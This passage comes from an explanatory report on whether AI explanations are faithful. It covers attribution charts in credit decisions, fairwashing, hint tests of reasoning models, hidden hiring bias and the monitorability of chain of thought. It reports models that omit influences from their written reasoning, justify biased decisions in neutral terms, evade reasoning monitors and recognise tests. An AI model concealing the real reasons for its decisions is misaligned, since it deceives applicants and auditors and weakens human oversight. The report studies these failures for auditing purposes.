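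A bad explanation can still get a good result. The fall to 14% does not show whether replacing postcode, which the explanation omits, would have produced a similar fall. A good explanation can also get a bad result when inputs overlap. If a model refuses anyone with a payment 30 days late or 60 days late, replacing either input alone may change nothing, and both will look irrelevant. The replacements may also create applicants who could not exist, and the model's output for them is a poor guide to how it treats real people. A variant called Remove and Retrain retrains the model without the top-ranked inputs, but Krishna and colleagues note that people who use post-hoc explanations often have no access to the model.

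Randomisation checks test whether an explanation depends on what the model learned. The tester replaces the model's learned parameters with random numbers, or retrains it on shuffled outcomes, and produces the explanation chart again. If the chart barely changes, it reflects the data or the explanation method more than the model. An unfaithful explanation can still pass, because a chart with every bar pointing the wrong way would also change when the model did.

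Computing any of these measures requires the model or a set of its decisions, so someone with only a single chart can't do it. They can ask the provider for the results, and should also ask which measure it used.

### Two methods, one decision

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Twenty-two said they almost always use several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The researchers used the interviews to develop several measures of agreement. Suppose one chart ranks employment, debts and income in that order, and another ranks debts, employment and income. Employment and debts each count in the same direction in both charts, but income counts in the applicant's favour in the first and against in the second. Feature agreement is 3 out of 3, because both charts include the same inputs. Rank agreement is 1 out of 3, because only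 income has the same rank in both. Sign agreement is 2 out of 3, because only employment and debts keep the same direction. No input matches on both rank and sign.

The researchers applied these measures to two datasets: COMPAS, which describes criminal defendants with seven inputs, and German Credit, which describes 1,000 loan applicants with twenty. They compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient-based methods, which use a model's internals to calculate how fast its output changes when an input changes slightly. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants, so inputs near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was stronger on German Credit, and at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, a simpler model that adds up weighted inputs.

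The methods agreed more on which inputs were in the top five, but there were only seven inputs, so two random picks of five would share 3.6 on average. Some of the disagreement also isn't error. If an applicant has an average income, SHAP may give income a score near zero because it explains none of the gap between the model's output for that applicant and its average output, while a gradient method gives income a high score because a raise would help. Both can be right about the model, but a reader can't tell from a chart labelled "importance" which of these two things it measures.

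Recent credit studies find partial agreement between LIME and SHAP. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a model on 32,581 loan applications with 17 columns of input. LIME and SHAP shared 8 of their top 10 columns, compared with about 6 expected by chance, but their rankings were only loosely related (a rank correlation of 0.43, which could have been chance). *XALIGN* (2026) compared LIME with two forms of SHAP on German Credit. In all three, short loans counted in the applicant's favour or hardly at all, and several ranges of longer loans counted against, but the methods differed on where the effect peaked. The order of the columns matters to American lenders because adverse-action notices normally list no more than four reasons, so it determines which ones the applicant reads.

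Specialists have no settled way of choosing between conflicting charts. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of charts to 25 researchers and data scientists and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recent it was. Another third were that one chart better fitted their intuition, which is a judgement of plausibility. The paper's widely quoted figure, that 86% of practitioners used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve disagreements, comes from 14 people. Seven had personal rules, five had no method, and two suggested measuring fidelity.

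An auditor given only one chart could not have noticed that the explanation methods disagreed. Running several methods, as Fresz and colleagues suggest, would reveal the disagreement, unless the developer has made the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train a model so that explanation methods agree about it more.

### Explanations that fit some groups worse

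Suppose a simple explanatory model matches 92% of a bank's decisions. If it matches 94% for nine-tenths of applicants, it matches only 74% for the rest. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, looked for gaps of this kind in four settings:

| Setting | People | Prediction | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | Sex |
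| Law school | 20,427 | Passing the bar exam | Race (five groups) |
| Intensive care | 21,139 | Death in the unit | Sex |
| Criminal justice | 6,150 | Reoffending | Race (two groups) |

They explained two types of model with four methods, some of which imitate the model around one person and others across the whole dataset. Fidelity differed between groups by up to 7%, and was up to 21% lower for a disadvantaged group than on average. Rebalancing the groups when fitting the explanation reduced the gaps in some settings but did not eliminate them. *SoK*, a survey by Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023), describes another large experiment, which found that explanations were often of lower quality for minority groups and that the size of the difference depended on the model and the method.

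These gaps can make a model look fairer than it is, even if nobody intends it. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that an explanation misstates the difference in approval rates between two groups by exactly the difference between its average errors for each group. For example, a model might approve 70% of men and 50% of women, while the simple model that explains it approves 68% and 60%. The errors are −2 and +10 points, which differ by 12, so the explanation shows a difference in approval rates of 8 points instead of 20. If there are as many women as men, the simple model could still match 94% of the original model's decisions.

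A woman who received one of these explanations, or an auditor who read hers, could not tell that it came from the less accurate part, because the chart would look like anyone else's. An auditor could easily find the problem with a log of each person's group, the real decision and the simple model's decision, by counting how often the two decisions match in each group.

### Fairwashing in the laboratory

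Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues coined the term "fairwashing" in *Fairwashing* (2019), which showed that an algorithm could find simple rule lists that closely matched an unfair model but looked fairer. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) measured how much fidelity such an explanation must lose in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*. They trained four types of model on each of four datasets and looked for simple models that showed at most half the original model's unfairness, under four definitions of unfairness. The table gives their results for logistic regression explanations.

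| Dataset | Groups | Real gap in favourable or unfavourable predictions | Lowest fidelity with unfairness at least halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Sex | 16–17 points | 92% |
| Bank Marketing | Age | 9–10 points | 96% |
| COMPAS | Race | 24–28 points | 81% |
| Default Credit | Sex | 2–3 points | 90% |

The misleading explanations were nearly as accurate as honest ones of the same type. The credit result is less impressive than it looks because there was little unfairness to hide. COMPAS had the largest gap and the lowest fidelity, which suggests that hiding more unfairness tends to lower fidelity.

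Testing a misleading explanation on new people may not expose it. Aïvodji and colleagues built each explanation for a "suing group", the people who might challenge the decisions, and then tested it on people outside that group. Fidelity and apparent fairness were similar in both groups. The explanations also often worked for other models. In one case on the income data, an explanation built for a neural network matched 95% of that network's decisions, and 94%, 95% and 93% of the decisions made by three other types of model. Some other combinations did not stay within the fairness limit. Models trained on the same data tend to make similar decisions, so it is not very surprising that explanations often carry over, but it means that a company could update its model and keep the misleading explanation.

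Fidelity does set a limit on how much an explanation can hide. It follows from Balagopalan and colleagues' theorem that, for differences in approval rates,

hidden gap ≤ (1 − fidelity) / share of the smaller group.

With 95% fidelity and two equal groups, an explanation can hide up to 10 percentage points of unfairness. If the smaller group makes up a fifth of applicants, it can hide up to 25. An auditor can work this out from the fidelity and the smaller group's share of applicants, and will often find that high fidelity still leaves room for serious discrimination. Aïvodji and colleagues suggest a more precise check, but it needs a specialist, who calculates the range of unfairness among all simple models that reach a given fidelity. If the range is wide, the provider could have chosen an explanation that shows almost any level of fairness.

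Researchers have also made attribution methods hide discrimination. Popoola and Sheppard cite several studies in which LIME and SHAP produced innocent-looking explanations for models that discriminated. They conclude that post-hoc methods can never certify that a model reasons in the same way about different groups. An auditor can still test the model's decisions for discrimination. But a chart with no bar for race or sex is no evidence that the model ignores them, and a reader cannot tell from the chart alone whether it is manipulated or faithful.

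### Vendor tools and lenders' tasks

The most practical evidence comes from FinRegLab, an American non-profit research organisation, which worked with two Stanford professors to test commercial explanation tools. Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, took from credit-bureau data 3,000 credit-card applicants whom a model would have refused because it estimated their risk of default at above 10%. Five companies named four reasons for each refusal, as a lender would in an adverse-action notice. The research team did the same with free versions of LIME and SHAP. The more complex models used 652 inputs.

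The researchers used two main tests of faithfulness. In the nearest-neighbour test, they found another applicant who was as similar as possible on the four named inputs. If those inputs explain the refusal, the model should refuse the neighbour too. In the perturbation test, which is similar to the deletion test, they changed the four inputs in the applicant's favour where possible and ran the model again. The table shows average results for the complex models.

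| How the tool chose four reasons | Neighbours accepted | Refused applicants accepted after the changes | Reasons in common between two such tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, strongest push towards refusal | 4% | 13% | 1.8 of 4 |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 0.3 of 4 |
| Random inputs | 33% | 2% | – |

On these models, LIME's reasons were only slightly better than random ones. On a logistic regression with 44 inputs, LIME did much better, and its reasons had a larger effect than SHAP's in the perturbation test.

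SHAP also did worse when the tool ranked inputs by the size of their effect in either direction. For the applicant with −15 for employment, −8 for debts and +9 for income, this ranking lists income as the second reason for refusal, although income helped the applicant. Ranking inputs by how much they counted towards refusal correctly puts debts second. In the nearest-neighbour test, the model accepted up to 24% of neighbours for the worst SHAP-based tool, compared with at most 6% for any tool that ranked inputs by how much they counted towards refusal.

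The tool's provider mattered much less. The free versions did about as well as the commercial ones, and tools that used the same method and ranking gave broadly similar results. Any compliance officer can ask which method produced the reasons and how the software ranked them, and the answers are therefore stronger evidence than a well-known vendor's name. A list of four reasons doesn't include those answers, but if it came with signed scores, the officer could notice a reason that had counted in the applicant's favour.

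These results are more encouraging than those of most earlier experiments. The inputs named by the best tools did better than random inputs and better than the inputs most closely correlated with them, which is some evidence that the tools were not just finding stand-ins for the inputs that mattered. Even the best tools often disagreed on the exact inputs, though much of that disagreement disappeared when the researchers grouped related inputs, such as different measures of late payment. But Blattner and Spiess stress that they had no true answers to compare with, so they could rank the tools but not show that any of them named the most important inputs. The data ended in 2017, and the models were less refined than those lenders use.

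The study also tested the tools on fair lending, by using them to find the inputs behind differences between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones. Some tools found inputs that accounted for much of the difference. Yet removing the few inputs that companies recommended dropping barely improved fairness and made the model less accurate. Automated searches for alternative models worked better. No tool was best at every task, so a good result on refusal letters doesn't show that a tool is suitable for a discrimination audit.

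Blattner and Spiess could not test the last step, in which a lender turns the inputs into reasons that a customer can read, because the credit bureau had masked some of the input names. Pratama and Tseng tested one way of doing this. They gave a small language model the four strongest factors in a credit decision, with the direction of each, and told it to write two or three sentences. In the one case they audited, the model wrote that three factors raised the risk when the attributions showed that they lowered it. An auditor with only the text would have had no reason to doubt it, but anyone who also had the attribution chart could have caught the mistakes by checking whether each reason matched the direction of its bar. One case is not enough to estimate an error rate, and a newer model might do better, since this one was tiny by 2026 standards.

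## Experiments on the written reasoning of language models

A language model that screens loan or job applications can write out its reasons before it decides, and an auditor can read them without training. But the auditor has no attribution chart to check them against. To test whether a chain of thought is faithful, researchers have to change the prompt or the reasoning and see what happens to the answer.

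### How a hint test works

A tester gives a model a multiple-choice chemistry question whose correct answer is C, and the model answers C. The tester then asks the question again, adding that a Stanford chemistry professor believes the answer is B. If the model still answers C, the hint had no visible effect, and the tester sets the case aside. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the tester checks whether the chain of thought mentions the professor. A chain of thought that discusses only reaction rates before concluding B leaves out what probably changed the answer.

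The usual result is

faithfulness rate = (changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all answers the hint changed).

If the hint changes 300 out of 1,000 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 210 of those 300, the rate is 70%. This is how often the reasoning acknowledges the hint when the hint changed the answer. The other 700 answers are excluded, so the rate doesn't show how often the hint changes answers.

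The test needs only query access and the reasoning text. It also gives the tester a known influence on the output to compare with the explanation, which the experiments on scoring models mostly lacked. However, the tester learns only about the planted cue, so a model that always mentions professors in its reasoning may still omit the influence of postcodes.

### The first experiments

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they planted cues such as a pattern in the position of the right answers, or an answer attributed to an authority. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned them.

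In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited the model's reasoning and left the question unchanged. They used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and collected 100 chains of thought for each question. A typical chain had four sentences. In one experiment, they cut the chain off after each sentence and had the model answer from what was left. If the model gives the same answer with one sentence as with four, the last three probably didn't contribute to it.

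In a second experiment, the researchers inserted a mistake into the model's reasoning and let it continue from there. One question stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, and asked what share of the whole population own at least four. When they changed the 24% in the reasoning to 20%, the model worked out 6%, which wasn't among the options. It then chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%, so in this case its answer clearly depended on the text.

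The table gives results for four of the eight sets. Each dependence score is the area above a curve that plots how often the edited reasoning leads to the original answer. A score of zero means the edits never changed the answer.

| Questions | Dependence, reasoning cut short | Dependence, mistake added | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
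| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on the easy science questions. Larger models relied on their reasoning less than smaller ones on most of the tasks, and models also relied on it less for easier sums. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies little on the written reasoning when it can already answer confidently.

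They also tested two ways the reasoning might help the model without informing the reader. Replacing the text with rows of dots, which gives the model the same extra computing time, didn't improve accuracy. Rewording the text left performance about the same, so the model wasn't relying on a code hidden in the phrasing. These results are reassuring, but they come from a 2023 model.

Editing a model's written reasoning and adding hints to its prompt detect different failures. Suppose a loan officer's note leads the model to write a paragraph that focuses on the applicant's short employment and doesn't mention the note, and the model then refuses the loan because of that paragraph. The reasoning would appear faithful in Lanham and colleagues' editing experiments, because the answer depends on the text. A hint test would catch the omission, because removing the note would change both the paragraph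 and the answer.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues planted six kinds of hint in exam questions to test reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. Young reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so an auditor shouldn't take length as a sign of faithfulness.

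Young also describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If this holds more widely, anyone checking a lender could have trouble detecting that its model uses postcodes. A postcode that predicts default is a helpful cue, and the reasoning in this experiment almost always left out helpful cues.

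### Twelve models and 10,276 changed answers

Chen and colleagues' percentages come from only two models. In March 2026, Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. They came from nine families and ranged from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Young used 498 questions, 300 from a broad exam-style benchmark called MMLU and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints. For each question, Young picked a wrong answer at random, and all six hints pointed to it.

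One hint reordered the options so that the wrong answer came first. It changed few answers and left no wording to look for in the reasoning, so the main results cover the other five hints. Those five changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of the runs in which they appeared. The last column gives the share of these 10,276 runs in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint, according to Young's main grader, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.

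| Hint | What Young told the model | Answers changed | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags attached to the question list this answer as the key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
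| Unethical | Someone without authorisation found this answer in the key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The models acknowledged hints most often when they involved breaking rules and least often when they involved social pressure. For an auditor of ordinary decisions, this is less helpful than the reverse would be. A bank's files seldom contain stolen answer keys, but they often contain a colleague's opinion or the result of an earlier application, which resemble the two hints the models acknowledged least.

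The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the variation. Two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%, so a buyer can't infer much from a vendor's claim that its model is larger than a competitor's.

Hints may not have caused all of the unacknowledged changes in answers. Young used settings that make a model's output nearly repeatable, but each model answered each question without a hint only once. When two options are close to tied, a model may switch between them by chance. If it switches to the hinted answer and its explanation doesn't mention the hint, the test counts the explanation as unfaithful. This probably lowers the measured faithfulness rates a little, mostly on the hardest questions.

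The text an auditor reads matters at least as much as the model that wrote it. A reasoning model produces a chain of thought and then a final answer, which often includes a short explanation. Young searched both texts for words such as "professor" or "grader" and found them in the chain of thought in about 87.5% of cases and in the final answer in about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but a simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning, whatever it contains. Either way, someone who receives only the final answer usually won't see any mention of the hint, even when the chain of thought discusses it.

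### The same answers with three different scores

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' experiment and 74.8% in Young's. Young gives three likely reasons: the newer hints were more explicit, the model may have changed in the meantime, and the graders applied different criteria. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) isolates the effect of the criteria by grading the same 10,276 answers in three ways.

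The first grader was a list of 38 text patterns, which marked the reasoning as faithful if it contained a phrase such as "the professor suggested". The second applied the same patterns, then passed the cases without a match to a panel of three language models, which decided by majority vote whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The third was Claude Sonnet 4, which judged in every case whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. The overall faithfulness rates were 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%, respectively.

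| Model | Answers changed | Text patterns | Patterns, then panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 899 | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 997 | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,193 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1,308 | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 732 | 37.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 612 | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
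| All 12 models | 10,276 | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The choice of grader also changes the ranking. Qwen3.5-27B comes first of the 12 models under the second grader and seventh under the third, while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.67, but with only 12 models the true correlation could plausibly be between 0.16 and 0.90.

The graders disagreed most about the professor. On the 2,034 answers that this hint changed, the second and third graders both found 1,095 faithful and both found 54 unfaithful. In 883 cases, only the second grader said faithful, and in 2 cases only the third did. They agreed 56.5% of the time, which sounds better than it is. The second grader passed 97.2% of the cases and the third passed 53.9%, so two graders who handed out verdicts at random in those proportions would agree 53.7% of the time. Cohen's κ measures how far agreement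 exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could:

κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.06.

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. For the hints about the grading system, κ was 0.42, which researchers conventionally call moderate agreement.

The disagreement comes from the difference between mentioning a hint and acknowledging that it influenced the answer. In a typical disputed case, the model notes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry, and writes that it also arrives at B. The text patterns mark the case as faithful because the model mentions the professor. Claude Sonnet 4 marks it as unfaithful because the model presents its own analysis as the reason for its answer and doesn't acknowledge that the hint mattered. Metadata hints sometimes produced the reverse. One model wrote that an answer fitted "the expected format", which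 matched no pattern, but Claude Sonnet 4 read it as an indirect reference to the hint.

Young considers both standards defensible, but the stricter one seems closer to what the rules require for compliance work. The model gave a different answer when there was no professor, so its claim to have reached B independently is doubtful, and a reader who believed that claim would be wrong about why the model chose B. A lender's model might likewise write that it has noted the postcode but is refusing the loan because of short employment, when the postcode was the actual reason. The looser standard is good enough for an auditor who only wants to know which factors to investigate.

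Suppose a company's policy requires a score of at least 80%. Of Young's 12 models, five pass when graded by the text patterns, seven when graded by the patterns and panel, and three when graded by Claude Sonnet 4. Only DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale passes under all three. A vendor could get the result it wanted by choosing the grader, without falsifying anything.

The overall rate also depends on the mix of hints. The two rule-breaking hints, which the models disclosed relatively often, account for 59% of the changed answers. If each of the five hints counted equally, Claude Sonnet 4's overall rate would fall from 69.7% to 63.3%.

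An auditor may also care less about the rate than about how often an unacknowledged hint decided the answer, as a share of all hinted runs. That share was about 6% for MiniMax-M2.5 and 17% for Qwen3.5-27B, although their rates by Claude Sonnet 4's standard were similar, at 73.1% and 68.3%. The shares differ more because the hints changed 554 of MiniMax's answers and 1,308 of Qwen's, out of 2,490 hinted runs each.

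A single percentage is of little use unless readers also know which hints were used, what instructions the grader received, how many answers changed, and whether the grader read the chain of thought or the final answer. Readers can ask for these details without technical knowledge. Young recommends that testers publish the full grading method and report a range from at least two graders. Grading costs little, since Claude Sonnet 4 graded all 10,276 cases for $48.99. But nobody has compared these graders with human judgements of the same cases, so a range shows how much the graders differ but not which one is right. All three graders also read only the text, so they cannot confirm what happened inside the model.

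### Measures that do not need a hint

A hint test covers only the cues that somebody thought to plant. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, propose measures that should work for any task. They call the prompt P, the chain of thought C and the answer A, and list three conditions for a faithful chain:

- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low. H measures uncertainty, so this means that someone who reads only the reasoning can predict the answer.
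- Completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. Once a reader knows the reasoning, the prompt gives no further help in predicting the answer.
- Necessity: changing C changes A. This is roughly what Lanham and colleagues tested with their edits.

The written reasoning is incomplete if the loan officer's note makes the model more likely to refuse directly, rather than through that reasoning, because someone who had seen the note could predict the answer better than someone who had read only the reasoning.

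Jia and colleagues estimate these conditions in several ways. Some measures compare the model's answers with and without access to the prompt or the reasoning. Others use gradients to see whether the answer is more sensitive to the words of the prompt or to those of the reasoning. To check these measures, they ran hint tests on two models. Four language models acting as graders found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of the cases where the hint changed its answer, compared with 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The sufficiency measure and the gradient measures ranked the two models in the same order as the hint tests. One measure of necessity, which removes the model's access to its reasoning and records how much the answer shifts, ranked them in the opposite order.

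This validation is weak because it uses only two models, and an uninformative measure has an even chance of ranking two models correctly. The standard of comparison is also a hint test, which has all the grading problems that Young describes. The validation does show that two reasonable measures of the same property can give opposite results.

The three conditions also don't rule out omissions, which matter for audits. Suppose the officer's note leads the model to write a one-sided paragraph about employment, and the model then follows the paragraph. Someone who reads the paragraph can predict the refusal, the note adds nothing further, and a different paragraph would have produced a different answer. All three conditions hold, but the applicant never learns about the note. Good results on such measures are evidence that the model used its reasoning, but not that the reasoning mentions everything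 that shaped it.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) includes a framework called FaithMATE for examining how reliable existing measures of chain-of-thought faithfulness are. It concludes more generally that no single measure suffices for all tasks. For now, auditors should not assume that a score on any one measure shows how faithful an explanation is.

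### Screening job applicants

Exam questions with planted hints from professors are very different from compliance work. Hiring is much closer to it, and sending two identical résumés under different names is an established way to test hiring decisions without relying on anyone's explanation.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran this test on several open models and on commercial ones, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used real information technology résumés and changed the names to signal race and gender. The models decided whether to invite each candidate to an interview, sometimes answering only yes or no and sometimes writing a brief chain of thought first. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement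 of fair hiring principles.

When the test included only a résumé and a simple task, the instructions worked and the models showed little bias. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points. Wherever bias emerged, it favoured Black candidates over White candidates and women over men.

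The written reasoning didn't reveal any of this. The models justified the biased decisions in neutral terms, and Karvonen and Marks conclude that monitoring the chain of thought fails to detect demographic bias. Removing names didn't reliably prevent the bias either. When the researchers added membership of an alumni group to anonymised résumés, the models treated graduates of Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black institutions, differently from graduates of Georgetown and Emory. The gap shrank when the researchers neutralised the models' internal representation of race, which suggests that race was at least part of the reason, though a college may also signal prestige or region.

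A reader could easily miss this bias. If a model interviews 52% of candidates with one kind of name and 40% of identical candidates with another, most decisions would be the same under either name, and the rest would concern borderline candidates, who always have some real strengths and some real gaps to cite. Each sentence of the reasoning can be accurate, with the bias lying in which facts the model stresses. Comparing pairs of applications that differ only in the name makes the bias visible. With a gap of 12 points, at least 12 pairs in every 100 get different decisions, so 24 pairs would give a 95% chance of finding one. Showing that the difference is systematic would take many more pairs, because a language model's answers may also vary from one run to the next.

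In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications each and found that the direction of hiring bias had reversed across model generations. Only one model favoured White-coded names, and it also favoured male-coded ones. An auditor who reads the reasoning for signs of the prejudice they expect may be looking for the wrong one, and a finding about one model may not apply to its replacement.

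Gao and colleagues told the models to answer with a single word, so there was no reasoning to examine. Their experiment still shows that a language model can decide whether to advance a candidate without writing anything down, and Lanham and colleagues found that models' answers depend least on their written reasoning in tasks they can do without it.

### Whether incomplete reasoning is still worth reading

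Some researchers think this literature has made people too dismissive of written reasoning. The blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* argues that the experiments answer an easier question than the one people care about. Nobody knows how a large model reaches an answer, so researchers test whether the answer depends on anything besides the written reasoning. Depending only on the written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for that reasoning to be honest. For example, if a question is easy, the model may settle on the answer at once and then write an accurate account of why, and editing the account won't change the answer.

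The post compares Lanham and colleagues' edits to a machine that takes over a person's voice. Someone asks you which language people speak in Paris, and the machine makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian. You then regain control for the last word. If you say "French", you contradict what you have just said, and the experimenter records you as unfaithful. Larger models know more of the answers, so they will more often correct the planted error, and their lower scores may reflect competence. Lanham and colleagues' own explanation is much the same. (The post's author has since withdrawn its account of Turpin and colleagues' experiment, but not its main conclusions.)

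This is a fair objection to the editing experiments, but it is weaker against the hint tests, in which nobody interferes with the reasoning. The post's reply to those tests is that people don't list every influence on their decisions either. That is true, and it might excuse a model that omits a minor factor. But a lender under Regulation B must give the principal reasons, and the officer's note is not a minor factor if the model would have approved the loan without it.

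The post's best argument concerns difficult tasks. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, so to carry out a long chain of steps, it has to pass intermediate results forward through the written text. When a problem is too hard to solve in one go, the steps must appear in the text in some form, and ordinary language is the easiest form for a model trained on it. However, the author expects unfaithful reasoning where training pushes models to hide things.

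In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI built tests of how well a monitor, typically another language model, can detect particular properties of a model's behaviour. OpenAI's summary of the results, *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, describes most leading reasoning models as fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, also call chain-of-thought monitoring imperfect but promising, and recommend using it alongside other safeguards.

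So reasoning text can be informative without being complete. How informative depends on how often the model would have mentioned the factor in question. Let p be the auditor's estimate, before reading, that a forbidden factor changed the decision, and r the share of such cases in which the model says so. If the model never blames a factor that played no part, then after reading a text that omits the factor, the probability that it mattered is

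p(1 − r) / (1 − pr).

An auditor might start with a 20% suspicion that a model used a forbidden factor, then find no mention of it in the model's written reasoning. If r, the rate at which models mention a factor they used, is 69.7%, Young's overall figure, the suspicion should fall to 7%. If r is 35.5%, as with the consistency hints, it should fall only to 14%. If r is close to zero, as Karvonen and Marks's results suggest for race and gender, it should stay at about 20%, and the auditor has learned almost nothing. Reasoning that does mention a forbidden factor is much stronger evidence and always worth following up.

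The argument from difficulty is also weakest for the decisions a compliance auditor most needs to check, such as refusing a loan or rejecting a résumé, because these take only one judgement. Misusing a computer system over hundreds of steps, by contrast, takes a plan that the model has to record somewhere. Even when a task does require written reasoning, the protection may be weaker than it looks. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues that necessity comes in levels, and distinguishes the steps a model took from what influenced it. A model might have to write out its arithmetic to assess a mortgage without having to write down why it chose a pessimistic figure for the applicant's income.

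### Models that need to write less

The argument from difficulty also depends on what counts as difficult, and that is changing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

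One of those properties is a model's need to write out its reasoning. AISI measured the hardest mathematics problems that models could solve with no written working. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that the previous limit was problems that would take a strong competition student about 6 minutes, while GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40. These times are estimates of difficulty and don't translate directly to reviewing credit files or résumés. But a model that can solve such problems without written working is unlikely to need it to compare an applicant's income with their debts.

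The second change is in how well models can control what their reasoning contains. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that this ability was limited and thought it unlikely to be a major risk at the time. By December, AISI found recent models better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when explicitly told to, although they still struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no figures on how often models do anything similar in ordinary use.

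OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks for the causes. Models that are better at predicting text, the skill taught in the first stage of training, can do more without written reasoning, and some design changes have the same effect. Later stages of training can increase a model's control over its text. OpenAI acknowledges that both abilities are only rough indicators of monitorability, but it expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's earlier result that further training at the current scale did little harm to monitorability. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because the earlier work tested monitors directly and the later work measured conditions that monitors depend on.

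AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that is hard to conceal or that takes long reasoning to carry out. It sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own. It also found that models often consider whether they are being tested. 凤凰网 reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs in one pre-release evaluation. A hint test with an implausible Stanford professor is easy to recognise as a test, so a model that scores well on one may not do as well on ordinary files.

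A provider could report more than a single score. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers track five conditions, all of which must hold for monitoring to work, with a separate indicator for each. The conditions form a sequence, so when several indicators show a problem, the earliest one marks where monitoring first failed. An auditor who can't run the tests could still follow these indicators from one model version to the next. The experiments in this section provide little evidence on whether that auditor could read a chain of thought and judge it correctly, because the reader in nearly all of them was another language model.

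## Experiments on people who read explanations

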